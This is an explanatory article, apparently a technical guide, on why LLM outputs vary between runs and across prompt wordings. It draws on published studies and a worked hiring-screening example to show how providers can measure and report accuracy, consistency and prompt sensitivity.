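Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates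 this with a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A common explanation for why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next is inadequate, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many sums at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. But multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and the operations a model needs for writing text don't depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

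To use its chips efficiently, a server groups incoming requests into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A large batch provides enough work for each GPU core to compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, spreads them over several cores and adds up the partial totals. Both methods are correct up to rounding, but they add the numbers in a different order.

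An application that arrives during a busy morning can therefore get a slightly different score from an identical one that arrives on a quiet evening. No text leaks from one customer's request into another's. The operator can truthfully call the server deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But the recruiter controls only one of those requests, so the result looks random to her. Thinking Machines Lab expects the same problem on processors other than GPUs.

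A slight change in the scores usually makes no difference because one token is far ahead, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model at temperature zero. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software picked "know". In another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probability of "know" had fallen by three percentage points, which shows that rounding errors can grow considerably as they pass through a model.

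Once one word differs, the two texts diverge, because the model computes every later token from the text before it. If the screening system gives its yes or no immediately, the result can change only when those two tokens are almost equally likely. If it first writes several paragraphs about the applicant's experience, a different word early on may change how it assesses two years in a family shop.

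### Which tokens are at risk

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities instead of the finished texts. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four types of processor. In each configuration they placed an exam question in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 others and repeated the run 50 times. They compared the runs only up to the first point where the texts diverged, so that every probability came from the same preceding text.

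About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. These figures cover the ten most likely tokens at each step, most of which had almost no chance of being selected. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. It grew with batch size but hardly differed between models or processors.

Softmax explains this pattern. When only two tokens are in play, the probability of one depends on the gap between their scores:

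p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

If rounding raises a token's score by 0.1 relative to the alternatives, a token at 50% rises to 52.5%, while a token at 99% rises only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found that scores on one type of GPU varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the formula that converts scores to probabilities must suppress the variation near 0 and 1.

The researchers infer that models that write short answers, or assign high probability to most of their tokens, should be less affected. They also suggest that a developer could estimate the risk from the token probabilities in a single run, though they did not test whether this predicts changed answers. Every model in the study was small enough to run on one processor, and all the questions were in English. They expect more variation when a model runs across several processors, as the largest models do.

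### How much the answers change

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

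Both descriptions are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The number of distinct texts is therefore a poor measure of how often the content changes, and the model might have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question all 1,000 times.

Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy, which is closer to what a provider has to declare. They tested four downloadable models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, both with sampling and at temperature zero. At temperature zero, they ran each test in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores, roughly their typical distance from the average.

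Their most striking result is a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, for a "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. That test has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions like the screening company's test, the standard deviations were between 0.83 and 1.59 points, or about four to eight questions. If the screening system varied as much, its 450 correct answers could easily become 445 on different hardware, though a system that answers in one word would probably vary less.

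The large variation occurred with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and switching to 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of it. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was effectively zero on AIME and at most 0.23 points on MATH500. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab dispute this explanation, but the measurements don't depend on it.

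In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) studied a task closer to the judgements of a high-risk system. They turned real court cases into 500 questions about which of two parties should win, and put each question repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at temperature zero. All three models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Newer models have since replaced these, and the questions were hard. Borderline job applications are also hard to judge, and they are the ones for which an employer most needs a dependable answer.

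An average score can hide this sort of instability. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times on each of several models, with sampling switched on. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. At temperature 0.3, the small model Llama-3-8B scored about 59% on average. Its ten scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but it was consistent on only 53% of the questions.

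### What a provider can control

A provider that runs the model on its own machines can prevent the rounding differences with "batch-invariant" software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For most operations, the software always uses the same method of adding, even when another would be faster. For attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different parts of a text, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces each sum is split into, instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 items always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might make four pieces of 250 in one batch and divide the sum differently in the next.

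With this change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate trial on one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. Those figures date from September 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the code. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that later deterministic versions of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have a smaller slowdown, though it is still noticeable. Few recruiters would notice if a screening answer took slightly longer, so the screening company would mainly object to the computing bill.

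Calculating in 32-bit numbers is another option, but it doubles the memory a model needs. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Higher precision makes a flipped token much rarer but doesn't rule it out. Batch-invariant software does, but only while the hardware and software versions stay the same.

None of this is available to a provider that sends its requests to another company's servers, because that supplier decides how to form batches and which number format to use. The provider can set a seed if the supplier offers one, but Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response, according to its *Content generation parameters* page. Joshi and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI likewise promised only "mostly consistent" outputs from its own seed setting.

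Some newer models restrict or remove the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values produce an error. Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any value other than the default, which Anthropic lists as a breaking change from Sonnet 4.6. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also includes sampling settings among those that cause an error. Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since a late-2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* mentions requests that set a non-default temperature on it. A screening company that used Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero would lose that control when it upgraded.

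According to the same guide for Fable 5.2, developers can adjust how much effort the model puts into its "thinking", the reasoning it writes before an answer, but they cannot switch it off. More text before the answer means more places where two runs can diverge, although thinking may also make the model surer of its conclusion. Only repeated runs on real applications would show which effect is stronger.

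OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, ignores sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A provider that requests temperature zero through OpenRouter will get normal-looking answers and no warning, whereas a rejected setting would produce an error that a developer would notice. The provider could then record "temperature 0" in its technical documentation in good faith, although the setting had no effect.

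### Testing the claim "our system is deterministic"

Suppose the screening company runs a model on its own machines with batch-invariant software, and writes in the instructions for use that the system is deterministic. A tester could check this by submitting the same application at busy and quiet times and comparing the outputs. If they always matched, the claim would be true for that version of the system on that hardware. The company should state those conditions, because a new type of GPU or a software update could change some answers even if each version always gave the same output for the same input.

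If an unchanged application always got the same answer, a recruiter who saw a yes on Monday and a no on Tuesday would know that something had broken or that the company had changed the system, and would know to report it. Engineers investigating a complaint could reproduce the disputed answer exactly. Fairness is another argument for consistency, since Pinhanez and colleagues point out that giving customers different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination in many countries.

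Recruiters may wrongly read "deterministic" as "reliable". Pinhanez and colleagues found that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was consistent on 98% of questions at temperature 0.3, but consistently wrong on 18% of all the questions. Hydari and Iqbal add that always choosing the likeliest token can make text repetitive, so a setting that improves repeatability may reduce quality.

Determinism also does not remove near-ties. Suppose that for one applicant, the model's probability for "yes" is a tenth of a percentage point higher than for "no". With fixed arithmetic, she gets a yes every time. Another applicant with the same experience, whose CV differs by one word, may get a no every time, for no good reason. Most people apply for a job only once, so they are more likely to suffer from this kind of arbitrariness than from a changed answer on a second run.

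If a provider stored the answer to each application and returned it whenever the same application arrived again, it could truthfully claim that the same input always gives the same output. The model's arithmetic would be unchanged, and the original answer might still have been drawn at random.

### The case for letting answers vary

Joshi and colleagues, replying directly to Thinking Machines Lab, argue that developers should not make identical outputs their default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a fixed output shows only one of them. If the screening system gives one applicant a 51% chance of a yes and another a 99% chance, both get a yes at temperature zero. With sampling, 100 runs would give about 51 yeses for the first applicant and 99 for the second, so a recruiter would know to read the first application.

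Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals that are often all described as "deterministic". Bitwise determinism means that the output is identical to the last character. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies are stable, so an application that gets a yes in 70% of runs today will also get a yes in 70% of runs next month on other machines. Semantic stability means that the wording may vary but the meaning may not, as when the screening system rephrases its explanation but gives the same answer for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues would prioritise the last two goals. These conflict for a borderline application, however, because an answer that is reliably yes in 51% of runs is not stable in meaning.

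They also argue that tests with fixed outputs underestimate rare and dangerous responses, which show up only when testers sample many times. This objection is strong if the product samples in normal use and the provider tested it at temperature zero. It is weaker if the product never samples, because a response that only sampling can produce will not reach a recruiter. Either way, the provider should measure declared accuracy with the settings that customers will get. It can still sample more during testing to find fragile answers, then sell a product with fixed outputs.

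Fixed outputs do rule out one simple safeguard, which is to run each application through the screening system twice and flag any disagreement. If the system is deterministic, the two runs always match and nothing is flagged. The company could instead look at the probability of the final "yes" or "no", if its supplier reveals it. But when a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model produces that token. The probability can then be close to 100% even if another run would have reached the opposite answer.

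Pinhanez and colleagues recorded how often consistent answers were right, which allows a rough check of how much repeated sampling reveals about errors.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Share of consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
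| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% |

The small model's results support the case for sampling. At temperature 1, it answered only half the questions consistently, but 86% of those answers were right, far above its average. An overseer could have trusted the consistent answers more and concentrated on the rest, although that would have meant checking half the answers.

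For Llama-3.3-70B, the larger model from the same family, consistency was a much weaker sign that an answer was correct. At temperature 1, its most frequent answer was wrong on about 20% of the questions, and it was consistently wrong on 16%, so repeated sampling would have missed about four out of five of its errors. All these models are now old and had to answer without reasoning first, so the proportions for a current product could be quite different. The screening company can measure its own proportions by running each of the 500 test applications several times and counting how many of the wrong answers never change, since a recruiter who reviewed only the unstable answers would miss these errors.

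## How the wording of a prompt changes the result

Running an application through the screening system several times shows how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same, but in actual use the wording changes too. One employer writes "current nursing licence required" and another writes "you must be a registered nurse", and two applicants with identical careers describe them in different words. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a system's output or accuracy when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index for measuring prompt sensitivity, points out that the documents companies publish with new models often don't analyse it.

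### Separating wording from chance

Suppose the company rewords its prompt, runs the 500 test applications again and finds that 45 answers (9%) have changed. Some of those answers might have changed without the rewording, so the company has to run each wording at least twice. If two runs with the same wording disagree on 20 applications (4%), for both the old wording and the new one, then the rewording accounts for the other five percentage points.

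This subtraction has an exact meaning. For one application, let p be the probability of a yes with the old wording and q the probability with the new one. Two runs with the old wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with the new wording with probability 2q(1 − q). One run with each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-wording figures leaves:

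p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The result is zero only if the rewording leaves the probability of a yes unchanged. An application that gets a yes in 90% of runs with the old wording and 30% with the new one contributes 0.36. The five points are the average of these contributions over all 500 applications.

### When a rewording changes the meaning

When rewording a prompt changes its meaning, the correct answer may change too. For example, the company might change "Does the applicant meet the requirements?" to "Is the applicant suitable?" A licensed nurse who can only work weekends meets the minimum requirements for a weekday job but may not be suitable for it. The correct answer for her has changed, so a different output is not evidence of prompt sensitivity.

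Reordering a list of criteria is harmless if an applicant must meet all of them, but not if the advertisement says "in order of importance" or if a criterion moves from above the word "ideally" to below it.

Translated CVs are harder still. The Polish word "licencjat" means a bachelor's degree, but a careless translator could turn a nursing degree into a nursing licence. The two CVs would then contain different evidence, so the system should treat them differently.

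In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change to a question as preserving its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A typo usually passes this test. They had a language model check samples of their altered questions, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds of change. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all the crucial information was kept.

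Only the employer can decide whether "registered nurse" includes someone registered abroad, because a job requirement means what the employer intended and has no answer key, as an exam question does. Whoever judges whether two versions of a CV are equivalent should know the occupation, and for a translation, both languages as well. Even experts differ: in *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) edited CVs to be stronger or weaker and asked 15 experts to review them, and the average agreement score was 81%. The provider can judge its own template, but it has an interest in the outcome. It should therefore settle which rewordings are equivalent before it runs the test, so that it can't dismiss one as "not equivalent" for hurting its score.

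A model can answer consistently even when the prompt is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports on programming tasks whose descriptions left out something important. For 50% to 73% of the tasks in one set, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs the model wrote behaved alike. The model followed one reading each time, and its output didn't show that another was possible. A screening system might likewise always count part-time bookkeeping as full experience when the employer meant full-time work.

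A system can also give stable answers because it ignores relevant information. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV. The average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but when asked for a plain decision, it still shortlisted the applicant every time. A system that shortlists every applicant would pass any test of prompt sensitivity. For every harmless rewording, the company should therefore also test a change that ought to alter the answer, such as deleting the nursing licence.

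### Three authors of one prompt

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) gives an example of a hiring prompt. A fixed message tells the model to act as a neutral evaluator and lists the criteria. The software then inserts the job description and the CV. In the invented screening system, the provider writes the fixed message, the deployer supplies the job description and the applicant supplies the CV.

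| Text | Author | Suitable test | What to document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Provider | Compare many templates, then test the chosen one on new applications | In the technical documentation: the exact template and the alternatives tried |
| Job requirements | Deployer | Have recruiters at several employers write the same requirements in their own words | In the instructions for use: accuracy across those wordings, and advice on writing requirements |
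| CV | Applicant | Present the same facts in several styles and layouts | In the instructions for use: how often the answer changes, and which formats cause trouble |

The system customers receive uses only one prompt template, so the provider may choose the best one it can find. But if it tries 30 templates on the same 500 applications and declares the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. The provider needs to score the chosen template on applications it did not use to make the choice.

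The provider can restrict the employer's wording, though it can't choose it. A form with a separate box for each requirement would remove much of the variation, but also some flexibility. If the provider leaves employers a free text field, the instructions must list their phrasing among the circumstances that affect accuracy.

Applicants are in the weakest position because they never see the instructions for use. Tests of how their wording affects the result should exclude CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model, because those belong under cybersecurity.

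### The early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts: capital letters, spacing, the style of numbering, and the punctuation between a label and its text. The words stayed the same, so few would dispute that the prompts were equivalent. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and compared the best score with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, a small model of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a provider can't simply look up a good format.

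Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, collected about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions for various tasks. Their analysis covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised the accuracy of a larger model from the same family by 46 points. In a smaller trial with four OpenAI models, the instructions supplied with the test produced higher scores than the average rewording in 72.5% of cases. A provider that tests only its own wording could likewise get a higher score than other wordings would typically give.

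### Is it an artefact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that crude scoring caused much of the variation in results between prompt wordings. Some earlier tests accepted an answer only if it matched an expected string of characters. Others compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, without using its written answer. Either method can mark a model wrong when its answer is correct but expressed in an unexpected form.

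Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's score under the older scoring method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under that method and half a point with the judge.

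Hua and colleagues' human check is less reassuring for a high-risk system. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers regard 73% as high, and agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, since any two would agree more often. But the result also shows that a steady average score can hide changes in individual answers, as it can with repeated runs.

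In a product, an answer that the software can't read is a real failure, so the company should score its tests with the same answer-reading software that its customers get.

Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a trial in which judge models picked the better of two responses under two equivalent prompts. One model chose the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and another on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, but *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with 100 judge prompts, 36% of which changed the ranking of the four models under test. Choosing the better of two texts is a vaguer task than checking an answer against a key, so this sensitivity affects the evaluation of the screening company's written explanations more than that of its yes-or-no answers.

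Vague prompts also explain some of the variation. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with fuller prompts that stated the task and listed the permitted answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across ten prompts was 14.4 points for the minimal prompts and 0.6 for the fuller ones. But the fuller prompts often did worse on a news-sorting task, and Pecher and colleagues conclude that clear instructions don't remove all the sensitivity. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which covers 132,000 prompt variants, also links good performance with low variation and attributes both to precise technical terms and explicit instructions.

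The 76-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much wording affects a carefully built product in 2026. The argument that sensitivity to wording is an artefact is strongest for average scores and model rankings, and much weaker for individual decisions.

### Newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which have both since been replaced by newer models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in accuracy that each type of change caused.

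| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5: average fall in points | GPT-5: average fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Damaged words in the prompt hurt both models' performance more than paraphrasing did. This matters for a screening system because badly scanned CVs contain many split words and stray spaces. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

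The same team also measured how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from wording. Their formula splits the total variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across wordings

Romanou and colleagues call the second term's share of the total "brittleness". Suppose two screening systems both average 90% accuracy over 20 wordings. If one gets the same 50 applications wrong under every wording and all the others right, its brittleness is 0%. If the other gets every application wrong under exactly two of the 20 wordings, its brittleness is 100%. Romanou and colleagues found a brittleness of roughly half for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these figures include some run-to-run variation.

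Reasoning step by step before answering slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of damage to the prompt's words, from 2.79 points to 2.38. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that five rewordings of the instructions changed a very small reasoning model's mathematics score only modestly. Both results are weak evidence about today's much larger reasoning models.

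### Tests on hiring

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of CVs in which one had more of the relevant qualifications. The models could pick one or abstain. When a person reworded the prompt, the share of correct picks fell by six percentage points on average. For Gemma 3 12B it fell from 96% to 69%, and all of that model's errors under the new wording were abstentions. When two candidates were equally qualified, it correctly abstained 89% of the time, up from 37%. The new wording apparently made the model more cautious without making it worse at reading CVs. In a system that can only accept or reject candidates, a similar shift would replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, and overall accuracy might barely change.

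In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how the presentation of a CV affects the score a model gives it. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each CV: a bulleted original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with layout damage typical of file conversion. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill. Six small models then scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates at a time.

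Changing the presentation changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Even the model best at recognising the stronger candidate changed 29.6% of its outcomes. For one model that Chen and Xiao examined more closely, layout damage had the largest effect (47%), followed by AI polish (40%).

These rates probably overstate what the screening company would see. Some of the pairs were equally qualified, so a tiny change in one score could reverse the order, and a move into or out of a tie also counted as a change. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters. A yes-or-no system changes its answer only when an applicant crosses the threshold. The company still has good reason to convert a sample of its 500 CVs to other layouts and count the changed answers.

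The order of CVs affects the result when a model compares them directly. Roy and colleagues tested four recent downloadable models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. All four chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest CV did best when it came last. The invented system avoids this problem by judging each application alone, but a version that ranked applicants would have to shuffle their CVs and repeat the comparison.

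None of these studies tested translated CVs or job requirements spread over several messages, so a provider whose customers use either has to run its own test.

### Choosing the wordings

A language model can write hundreds of paraphrases in minutes, but they may be too tidy to make a good test. In Castleman and colleagues' test, a machine's rewording generally made little difference to the results, unlike a human's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language. Recruiters are best placed to write test wordings for the screening system, since they will write the real prompts.

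Someone still has to check the wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues reviewed machine-written instructions by hand and found 90% valid for one group of tasks and 84% for another. They concluded that manual checking was unnecessary because removing the invalid instructions hardly changed the ranking of the models. That reasoning doesn't apply to declared accuracy, because a faulty instruction that lowers every model's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged but make the screening system look less accurate than it is.

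The company needs to test more wordings to find rarer problems. If one wording in 20 causes serious trouble, a random sample of ten will miss all such wordings 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10), and a sample of 20 will miss them 36% of the time. The company would need 59 wordings to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Far fewer are enough to estimate an average. Hua and colleagues report that on ARC-Challenge, 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more than 100.

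### Estimating 100 scores from 1,000 runs

Testing 100 wordings on all 500 applications would take 50,000 runs. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues developed, estimates all 100 scores from a small part of that grid. It borrows a formula from the statistics of school exams, in which a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty together predict the chance of a right answer. Here each wording i takes the pupil's place and has a quality θ_i, and each application j has a difficulty β_j:

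probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

If the quality exceeds the difficulty by 2.2, the chance is 90%. If they are equal, it is 50%.

If limited to 1,000 runs, the company would try each wording on ten applications and each application with two wordings, choosing the combinations at random within those limits. Software would then find the values of θ and β that best fit the 1,000 results and use them to predict the other 49,000. Each wording's estimated score would combine its ten real results with 490 predictions. Sorting the 100 estimates would show how many wordings do well, how many do badly and how far apart their scores are.

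On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with the number of runs needed to test two templates in full. The extremes of the distribution took more runs to estimate than the middle, which is a drawback for a provider that mainly wants to know how badly the model could perform for a customer with an unfavourable prompt.

The formula also assumes that a good wording helps with every application, so the estimate could miss a wording that causes errors only with nursing licences. Such effects are common. Template choice made a fairly small difference on MMLU as a whole, but within single subjects the gap between the best and worst template averaged around ten points for most models. PromptEval is therefore most useful for finding suspicious wordings, which the company can then run on all 500 applications. It can't assess wordings outside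 the pool.

### Four ways to report the result

Suppose 20 recruiters from different employers each rewrite the requirements for every job in the test, and the company runs all 500 applications with each recruiter's version. The system scored 90% with the company's own wording. With the recruiters' versions, it scores 91% twice, 90% five times, 89% five times, 88% four times, and 87%, 86%, 84% and 78% once each.

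| Summary | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 88.2% | That one recruiter got only 78% |
| Spread, from best to worst | 13 points | Whether low scores are common or rare |
| Lowest tenth | 84% or less | How far below 84% the scores go |
| Worst found | 78% | How rare it is, and whether worse wordings exist |

A provider would most like to report the average, which is a reasonable measure for customers as a group. But an individual employer gets only the results of its own recruiters' wording. For consumer products, Polo and colleagues recommend using the bottom 5% of the distribution to measure what someone unskilled at writing prompts will get. With only 20 wordings, the bottom 5% is a single score, so the bottom 10% is a slightly safer choice here.

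The spread can only stay the same or grow as a provider tests more wordings, so a careful provider that tries 100 will tend to report a larger spread than a careless one that tries five. The spread means little unless the provider also reports how many wordings it tested.

The worst score found has the same weakness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, whose worst prompt scored 9.4%. That was the lowest score among the prompts the testers tried, and others might score lower. Sclar and colleagues spent half of their testing budget looking for the lowest-scoring format, but they searched among ten formats per task and described the resulting gaps as lower bounds. The screening company can truthfully write "The lowest accuracy we found, with 20 recruiters' wordings, was 78%", but it hasn't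 shown that "accuracy never falls below 78%".

The company should also look at which errors produced that 78%. Suppose the recruiter had put all the requirements into one long sentence, and the system wrongly rejected 95 of the 400 qualified applicants instead of 20 and wrongly passed 15 of the 100 unqualified ones instead of 30. The company could rewrite this recruiter's text with one requirement per line and run the test again. If the wrong rejections fell back to about 20, the company could recommend that format in the instructions for use.

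## Expressing the variation in numbers

When the screening company first ran its test, the system judged 450 of the 500 applications correctly, or 90%. Suppose the company repeats the test many times with the same prompt and the score averages 89%. A recruiter can't tell from that average how often a second run would change an answer, and an employer can't tell how far its own results might lie from 89%. The company can work out both only if it has stored the result of every run on every application, not just the totals.

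Suppose the stored results show that 500 applications fall into three groups. The system always judges 400 applications (80%) correctly. Another 75 (15%) are borderline, and it gets each of these right with a probability of 0.6. It always gets the last 25 (5%) wrong. Real applications would have many different probabilities, but the same calculations work for any mix.

### Accuracy, disagreement and being right every time

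To find the average accuracy, the company multiplies each group's share by its probability of a right answer:

average accuracy = 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.89

A typical run therefore gets 445 applications right. The first run reached 450 because the system happened to get 50 of the borderline applications right instead of the expected 45.

Two runs can disagree only on a borderline application. Either the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round:

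disagreement rate = 0.15 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072

That is 7.2% of cases, or 36 applications out of 500. The share of cases that the system gets right in all five of five runs is:

0.80 + 0.15 × 0.6⁵ = 0.81

The company can't calculate this 81% from the average accuracy. Raising 0.89 to the fifth power gives 56%, which would be correct only if every application had the same 89% chance of a right answer.

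The company can observe the results of runs but not the underlying probabilities. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a system solved them in every run, in some runs or in none. After five runs of the screening test, about 406 applications would fall in the first group, 68 in the second and 26 in the third. Six or seven of the 75 borderline applications would get the same result in all five runs by chance, and more runs would show that most of these vary.

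### Two systems with the same accuracy

Now suppose a competitor's system is always right on 445 of the same applications and always wrong on the other 55.

| | Screening company's system | Competitor's system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| Disagreement rate | 7.2% | 0% |
| Right in all five of five runs | 81% | 89% |
| Right in at least one of five runs | 95% | 89% |
| Errors in a typical run | 25 that never change, 30 that might | 55 that never change |

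A recruiter using the first system could run every application twice and read the 36 that get conflicting answers. If she decided all 36 correctly, accuracy would rise to 92.6%. The remaining 37 errors would be the 25 permanent ones and 12 borderline applications that the system got wrong both times. The same procedure would find no conflicting answers in the competitor's system.

The competitor's errors may still be easier to deal with. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that when a system fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its users can take targeted precautions, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. If most of the 55 errors involved foreign diplomas, the competitor could warn its customers, and recruiters could read those applications themselves. This works only if the errors have something visible in common;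 otherwise, permanent errors are harder to catch than random ones.

Real systems can have the same average success rate but differ in consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing tasks, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each succeeded on 29% of tasks in a single attempt. GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight attempts on 16% of the tasks, and Kimi K3 on practically none. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from the US standards institute, describes a similar contrast between two sets of questions. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Their results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems than for the logic questions, but differed more from question to question.

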